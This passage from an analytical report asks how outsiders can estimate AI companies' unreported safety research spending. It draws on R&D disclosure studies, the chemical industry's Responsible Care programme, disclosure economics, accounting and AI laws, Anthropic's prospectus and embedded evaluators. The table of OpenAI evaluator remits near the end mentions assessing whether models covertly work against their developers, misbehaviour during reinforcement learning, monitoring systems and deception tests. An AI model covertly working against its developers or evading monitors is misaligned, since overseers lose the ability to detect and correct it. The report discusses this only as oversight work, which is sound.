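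Patents can show that a firm that doesn't report R&D spending does research, but not why it left the figure out. To study the reason, Koh and Reeb used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors for reasons unrelated to their own research. After switching auditors, firms that had patents but hadn't reported R&D became more likely to report it. They probably hadn't all just started doing research, so at least some had earlier chosen not to report it.

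*Measuring Innovation Around the World* (Koh, Reeb and colleagues, 2016) was a larger study, covering 37,272 listed firms in 29 countries from 1999 to 2012. It found that 30% of the firms with patents reported no R&D, and 69.7% of the firms that reported R&D filed no patents. Some of the firms without patents may have invented nothing, and others may have kept their inventions secret.

Researchers missed some patent applications only because they searched a single patent office. Among American firms that reported R&D, 69% never applied to the US patent office, but only 43% never applied to any of the 30 offices in the study. Finke's count of safety posts had the same fault because it missed Anthropic's alignment blog.

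As in other industries, an AI company may do safety work without reporting how much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left staff numbers out of their latest survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, but they publish safety papers. xAI, by contrast, once reported safety staff but has no papers on the institute's list.

Nearly nine in ten of Koh and Reeb's silent firms had no patents, and many of them probably did little or no research, so it would be a mistake to treat silence as a sign of hidden research. If a company publishes neither staff numbers nor papers, an outsider can reasonably suspect that it does little safety research, but can't be sure.

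Anyone who calculates an average or a ranking still has to decide how to treat firms that report no figure. According to the passages in *Financial statements*, accounting researchers often entered zero, while business strategy researchers often used the industry average or the firm's own earlier figure. In *Deleting unreported innovation*, Koh, Reeb and colleagues (2022) tested six methods and found that excluding these firms, or entering zero and flagging it, can bias the results. Wang and colleagues also enter zero in their scorecard when they find no evidence. There are too few AI developers for an average to help much, so a range is probably the most honest entry.

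The auditor test has no equivalent for safety research. A new auditor can ask why R&D is missing because it is a recognised item in company accounts, but safety research has no line of its own, so no auditor has a reason to ask about it. Companies may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to how much they spend.

### Other expenses relabelled as research

Even a published figure can mislead if a company gains by making it larger. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, measured how much of the R&D spending firms reported was actually other spending. Under China's InnoCom programme, firms that qualify as "high-tech" pay 15% corporate income tax instead of the standard 25%. To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its sales on R&D, and since 2008 that share has depended on the firm's size. The study mainly used tax records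 from 2008 to 2011, which covered about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year.

| Firm size (annual sales) | R&D needed, as a share of sales | Rise in reported R&D near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses at the threshold, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 50 million yuan) | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Medium (50–200 million yuan) | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Large (over 200 million yuan) | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

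The thresholds made the estimate possible because, without a tax break, the number of firms should change smoothly as R&D's share of sales rises, with no jump at 3%. Chen and colleagues found that firms clustered at the threshold for their own size and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low tax rates, did not cluster this way until the 2008 reform ended their advantage.

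A smooth curve fitted to the firms further from the threshold shows roughly how many firms would have reported each level of R&D without the tax break. Comparing the curve with the actual numbers gave the estimated increases in reported R&D in the table.

They then looked for the source of the extra R&D. Chinese accounting rules put R&D under administrative expenses, together with items such as office salaries and business travel. If a firm relabels $1 million of travel costs as R&D, its other administrative expenses fall by $1 million. These other expenses did drop suddenly at each threshold, and for large firms the drop was about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

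The drop alone doesn't measure relabelling, because firms that choose to reach the threshold may differ from those just below it. So Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm decides how much real research to do and how much to relabel, given the tax saving, the cost of research and the risk of punishment. They fitted it to the large firms, which did over 80% of the R&D. They estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported R&D on average, with 4.3% for a firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3% for one at the ninetieth. These estimates appear to describe only the firms that moved up to the threshold.

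(The working paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), gave 30% in its 2019 revision, but that was a share of the increase in reported R&D, not of the total.)

In the model, the tax break also led the median firm that responded to raise its real R&D by 16.4%. Some of the drop in other expenses may have been innocent, if firms cut overheads or started recording research that they had missed. Assuming that a quarter of the drop was innocent made little difference to the other estimates.

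This happened even though firms had to pass a special audit to qualify. Listed American companies have relabelled expenses too. Shen (2013) cites MaxWorldwide, which classified $26 million of ordinary operating expenses as R&D in 2001 and 2002. The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the company had no real R&D in either year.

The general finding probably applies to safety research, because AI companies benefit from the label and do similar work that they could relabel. A company can count a content moderation engineer as safety staff as easily as a Chinese manufacturer could count a travel bill as R&D. The 24.2% figure doesn't apply. Tax authorities audit R&D claims and can punish false ones. Nobody audits safety labels, so relabelling is less risky, but a better reputation is a vaguer reward than a tax cut of ten percentage points. The share for AI companies could be higher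 or lower.

Looking for clustering around a threshold wouldn't work here either. An open-ended pledge has no threshold, and even if a scorecard created one, a handful of companies would be too few to show clustering. But an outsider could still check whether a neighbouring category shrank. If a company reports 60 more safety researchers in a year when it hired only 10, and its product safeguard teams lost 50 people, most of the increase is relabelling or reassignment. To tell which, the outsider would have to know whether the 50 people changed what they worked on.

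### The chemical industry's pledge

The closest parallel to the AI companies' promises is Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989. Public trust in the industry had fallen after several accidents, especially one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members promised to make health, safety and the environment "a priority" in their planning. They also made an open-ended research pledge to extend knowledge by "conducting or supporting research" on the effects of their products. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

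King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database of emissions that factories must report. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and the number of members in the sample rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

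Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their peers, but this gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

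A second test compared the yearly rate at which firms cut emissions before and after the programme began. It gave these changes, in percentage points a year:

| Estimate | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| By firm | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| By firm, allowing for permanent differences | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| By facility | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| By facility, allowing for permanent differences | +19.3 | +10.7 |

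The difference between members and non-members is statistically significant in all four rows. King and Lenox concluded that members were improving no faster than before, which fits the results by firm. In the results by facility, members sped up, but only about half as much as non-members.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, so someone who looked only at members could have credited the programme with the drop in their emissions. The comparison with non-members makes that explanation doubtful, though it doesn't prove that members broke their promises. They may have reported their emissions more carefully, or improved in areas the database doesn't cover, such as preventing accidents.

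The result needs qualifying mainly because the programme later changed. The industry replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) drew on the original study and two later ones to discuss the problems of self-regulation, including free riding. King later argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often rely on outside checks and the threat of regulation. He also cited a federal report that credited the research with helping Responsible Care improve. This gives some support for outside checks, but it doesn't show that members' emissions fell faster afterwards.

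The study gives reason not to treat an AI company's signature as evidence of effort, since a company with a poor record may have the most to gain from signing. Responsible Care's critics could use emissions reports that the law required from members and non-members alike, but no comparable public database covers AI companies' safety staff or compute. The critics could also compare members with hundreds of non-members, whereas most leading American AI developers have signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or both. Even with complete staffing records since 2023, an outsider would have few similar companies to use in estimating what the signatories would have done without signing.

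## Why companies rarely publish the figures

Chemical firms report their emissions because US law requires it. According to a well-known result in economics, AI developers with good safety figures shouldn't need a law to make them publish. A company that gave safety an unusually large share of its research compute could publish the figure to win trust, and people would then ask why its rivals hadn't done the same. No leading developer appears to have published such a figure.

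### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. In their models, only the seller knows how good a product is, and the seller can withhold that information but can't lie about it. Buyers assume the worst about a seller who withholds it, so any seller whose product is better than the worst will disclose its quality.

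Suppose three companies give 18%, 6% and 3% of their research compute to safety. Outsiders prefer a higher share and know the three figures, but not which company each belongs to. If nobody publishes, they assume the average, 9%, for every company. The 18% company gains by publishing, so it does. Outsiders then assume 4.5% for the two that remain silent, so the 6% company publishes too, and outsiders can infer that the last company gives 3%. Economists call this process unravelling.

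It can stop early if publishing has a cost, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). If x is a company's share and c is the cost of publishing it, measured in the same units, the company publishes only if

x − c > E[x | silence]

The right-hand side is the figure outsiders expect a silent company to have. If c is 4 points, the 18% company still publishes, because the remaining 14 points are more than the 9 it would get if everyone stayed silent. The 6% company would have only 2 points left, less than the 3 it would get even if outsiders assumed the worst, so it stays silent and outsiders can't tell it from the 3% company. If c is 10 points, all three might stay silent, because the 18% company would have 8 points left after publishing but would get 9 if everyone stayed silent.

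Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that unravelling can also stop when publishing is free, if outsiders don't know whether a company has a figure. Suppose they think each company has a 50% chance of having calculated its share. A randomly chosen company is then equally likely to be in any of six cases: a share of 18%, 6% or 3%, each with or without a calculation. Only a company that has calculated a share of 18% publishes it. The average share across the other five cases is (18 + 6 + 3 + 6 + 3) ÷ 5 = 7.2%, so a company that knows its share is 6% looks better by saying nothing.

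Unravelling also requires figures that outsiders can verify and compare. If the company whose true figure is 3% can count its content filters as safety research and announce 20%, a company that honestly reports 18% gains very little.

Outsiders may not draw the right conclusion from silence anyway. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Makers of low-fat dressings had already labelled them voluntarily, while most fattier dressings had no label. The fattiest dressings lost sales once their makers had to label them, so shoppers can't have been assuming the worst about unlabelled ones. Silence probably harms an AI developer less than Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies, particularly when all its rivals are silent too.

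### The developers' reasons

Commercial secrecy is the best-documented reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. Revealing trade secrets is the kind of cost in Verrecchia's model.

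Secrecy is a better reason to withhold a company's total compute than the share it gives to safety. If Anthropic disclosed that it gave 5% of its research compute to safety, a rival would not learn how many chips Anthropic has or how it trains its models. OpenAI has already published the percentage drop in its chips for Astra-class models during one week of August, without publishing the number of chips. A single yearly percentage would also reveal much less than a breakdown by project, in which a sudden jump in compute for one line of research could tip off competitors that the research was working.

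The lack of an agreed definition of safety research is a real problem, but it is only an inference that this stops companies from publishing figures. A company that counts narrowly and publishes honestly will look worse than one that counts broadly. But supplying a definition hasn't produced many answers. The Future of Life Institute specified in its survey whom to count, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta still gave no staff numbers.

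Research that serves both safety and commercial purposes is hard to classify. If a $10 million experiment makes a model both more honest and more useful to customers, a company could reasonably count $10 million, $5 million or nothing as safety spending. Anthropic has acknowledged that its safety research has commercial value, though it hasn't given this as a reason for withholding figures. The ambiguity would be a poor reason to publish nothing, because a company could give a low and a high estimate and explain the difference.

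Legal exposure is another plausible motive, though it is also inferred. A claim that a company "prioritizes" safety research is harder to disprove than a claim that safety research gets 8% of research compute, which a former employee with internal records could refute. US securities law makes companies liable for materially false statements to investors. Investors generally don't have to show that the company meant to mislead them if the statement was in a prospectus, the document a company issues when it sells shares to the public. Senators questioned OpenAI about its promise of 20%, while companies with vaguer pledges had no percentage to defend.

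Companies are unlikely to admit to embarrassment, so the evidence for that motive will always be indirect. The most obvious reason for embarrassment is a low share. But a high share could also be awkward, because investors may see it as money spent on something other than growth. If the public would criticise 3% and investors would dislike 18%, withholding the figure avoids both reactions. The unravelling argument assumes that everyone prefers a higher figure, which may be false when a company is about to sell stock.

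### What accounting rules and AI laws require

None of the main rules that apply to American developers requires them to publish how much they spend on safety research, though some require closely related information.

| Rule | Closest information to a safety resource figure | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| US accounting for research and development (R&D) | Total R&D expense | The public, for listed companies |
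| US expense disaggregation rule | Pay, depreciation and other costs within that total | The public, for listed companies |
| Delaware law on public benefit corporations | Results on measures that the board chooses | Stockholders |
| California's SB 53 | How the company manages catastrophic risk | The public, with redactions |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Resources given to teams that evaluate models | The EU's AI Office |

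US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total R&D expense for each period. They don't require it to break the total down by purpose, so spending on an alignment experiment and spending on an attempt to make a chatbot faster go into the same figure.

The new disaggregation rule, which the US Financial Accounting Standards Board issued in 2024, divides costs by type instead. It applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, so companies that use the calendar year must first comply in their annual reports for 2027. A company with $10 billion of R&D might report $3 billion of employee pay, $1 billion of depreciation and $6 billion of other costs, with a description of what those are. Safety researchers' salaries would be part of the $3 billion. The cost of the chips they used would be in depreciation if the company owned the chips, and probably in other costs if it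 rented them. The rule will therefore give outsiders a better denominator for calculating safety's share of spending, such as total pay for research staff, but not the amount spent on safety.

A separate US rule could in principle require a company to publish its spending on safety research. Since 2024, listed companies have had to disclose significant expenses of each business segment if the executive who allocates resources regularly receives those figures. A company might therefore have to publish the cost of safety research if its chief executive regularly received that figure and the amount was large enough, but the company decides which reports its chief executive gets.

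Delaware law also lets companies choose which figures to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. At least every two years, such a company must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives for that purpose, the standards it uses to measure progress, and facts about how well it has done. The board could choose safety's share of research compute as one of those standards, or it could choose the number of papers published or hospitals served instead.

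California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they govern that work internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models. The law does not require them to report the staff, compute or money they devote to safety research, and it lets them redact trade secrets. It also penalises false statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow the published framework. Companies therefore have a good reason to leave staffing figures out of their frameworks, because falling short of one could break the law.

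The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering resources. Companies that sign it commit to giving appropriate staff, money, information and compute to the people responsible for managing severe risks. Their reports on each model must also describe the resources of the teams that evaluated it. Companies send these reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, while the public gets at most a summary without sensitive commercial information. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

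Even a full report under the Code would leave out much of the work a research pledge covers. Evaluating a finished model is different work from studying how to align future ones, so a company could double or abolish its interpretability group without changing the description of its evaluation teams. The word "appropriate" also doesn't specify an amount, and neither did "sufficient" in the Seoul commitments.

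### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's stock market listing was an opportunity to quantify its safety commitment for investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three weeks later, both refer on their cover pages to the company's "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility" and give its legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Neither cover page attaches an amount to the commitment.

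The listing made public several totals against which safety effort could be measured. R&D World, a trade publication, puts Anthropic's R&D spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion. Safety research would have cost about $195 million if it received 2% of that and about $1.95 billion if it received 20%, but readers can't tell from the R&D total which is closer to the truth.

The filing also disclosed $637 billion of computing commitments, including payments to SpaceX that could reach $3.1 billion a month (Fried, 2026, *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*). This weakens the case for secrecy somewhat, because competitors now know roughly how much computing Anthropic has agreed to buy and from whom. It is hard to see what else they would gain from knowing the percentage that goes to safety.

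Fried put Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million, which gives a rough minimum for the number of staff. Revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the previous one (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The year's revenue was therefore at least $28.4 billion, the approximate total for those two quarters, which implies at least 4,300 employees. The 40 full-time safety researchers an outsider counted in September 2025 would be under 1% of them, though Anthropic has surely hired more since.

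The evidence on safety spending itself is weaker. Mowshowitz read the filing closely, and none of his ten main takeaways is a safety budget. One is that Anthropic downplays its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A large safety budget would have been an obvious counterexample, so its absence from his list is a reason to doubt that the filing contained one, though a figure in the notes to the accounts might not have made the list. His criticism fits the idea that a company selling stock has little wish to advertise a high safety share, but he was judging the filing's tone, and Anthropic may simply have followed the usual style of such documents.

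Anthropic does publish some safety-related sums. It wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's $1 billion averages $200 million a year, or about 1% of its R&D spending if the second half of 2026 matches the first. The money is for checking models rather than for safety research in general, and "expect" is weaker than a promise. Companies seem more willing to announce what they will spend on outside work than how they divide their own resources, which would make sense if they choose figures that make a good impression.

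### What insiders can reveal

Much of what the public knows about safety resources at OpenAI came from people who worked there. Kokotajlo gave a staff count, and Kahn's sources described how executives refused requests for compute. Insiders can know about refused requests that would never appear in a company's accounts. But most insiders see only one or two teams, and those who leave unhappy are probably more willing to talk than those who got the compute they wanted.

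The law protects only some of these disclosures. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company. The act probably wouldn't protect a researcher who told a newspaper that safety gets 2% of research compute, because a small budget isn't in itself a violation and newspapers aren't among the covered recipients.

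The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI probably made employees less likely to disclose such figures, whichever side is right. OpenAI said it fired the safety researchers over a breach of trust, and the researchers said the dismissals would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns. Employees who believe OpenAI may expect it to treat leaking unpublished staffing or compute figures as a breach of trust too, while those who believe the researchers may avoid raising the subject at all.

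### Whether embedded evaluators could report them

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company, could obtain the figures without a leak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to this, at Anthropic. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data that included headcount and training compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own description, which mentions "training compute in each domain". The domains are probably stages of training, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, rather than safety and capability research.

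METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how much of that research is about safety. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

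The assessment also shows that a company's public statements can be accurate and still leave out the useful part. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A company could similarly say that safety receives "less than a tenth of our research compute", which would be true whether the share was 9.9% or 1%.

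In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR broader, employee-like access. Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They will publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto these, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures.

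The percentage of compute used for safety research doesn't fit any of those three examples, though Anthropic might still object to sharing it because it considers compute information commercially sensitive. The stated purpose of embedded evaluation could include checking such a figure. In its Accenture announcement, Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, and a pledge to do safety research is one. Anthropic also acknowledged there that no standards yet exist for what information evaluators should see. METR could reasonably ask for the figure, and a refusal would be informative.

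OpenAI's pilot programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four organisations, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their remits at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The remits all concern the behaviour of models and the safeguards around them, rather than how the company allocates its resources.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will assess |
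|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

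These evaluators may nevertheless come across evidence about resources. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, which is long enough to notice whether a safety group is short of chips. But Apollo can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that the alignment team received a third of the compute it had asked for, OpenAI could decline to confirm this. Without independent evidence, Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't disclose what the researcher had said.

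Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks of access, starting in early December, and can ask for more access during the pilot if OpenAI agrees to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, and its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Asking for staffing records would stretch Transluce's remit, which is to review tests, but how many people maintain those tests and how much compute they get could help explain why the tests miss things.

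A published refusal would have some value of its own because it could show that a figure exists. In the example based on Dye's model, the 6% company benefits from staying silent because outsiders can't tell whether it has calculated its share. If an evaluator confirmed that both silent companies had the figure, outsiders would lower their estimate from 7.2% to 4.5%, and the 6% company would do better to publish.

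OpenAI seems unlikely to give outside evaluators much access beyond the agreed subjects. Altman had promised them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo won't be able to answer its main questions. An evaluator that struggles to get evidence on its assigned subject is in a weak position to ask for budgets.

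Comparing companies would be harder still. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion include barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also stop one person from applying the same definition of safety research to both companies' records. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so two of its teams could use a common written definition if both companies let them count safety research.
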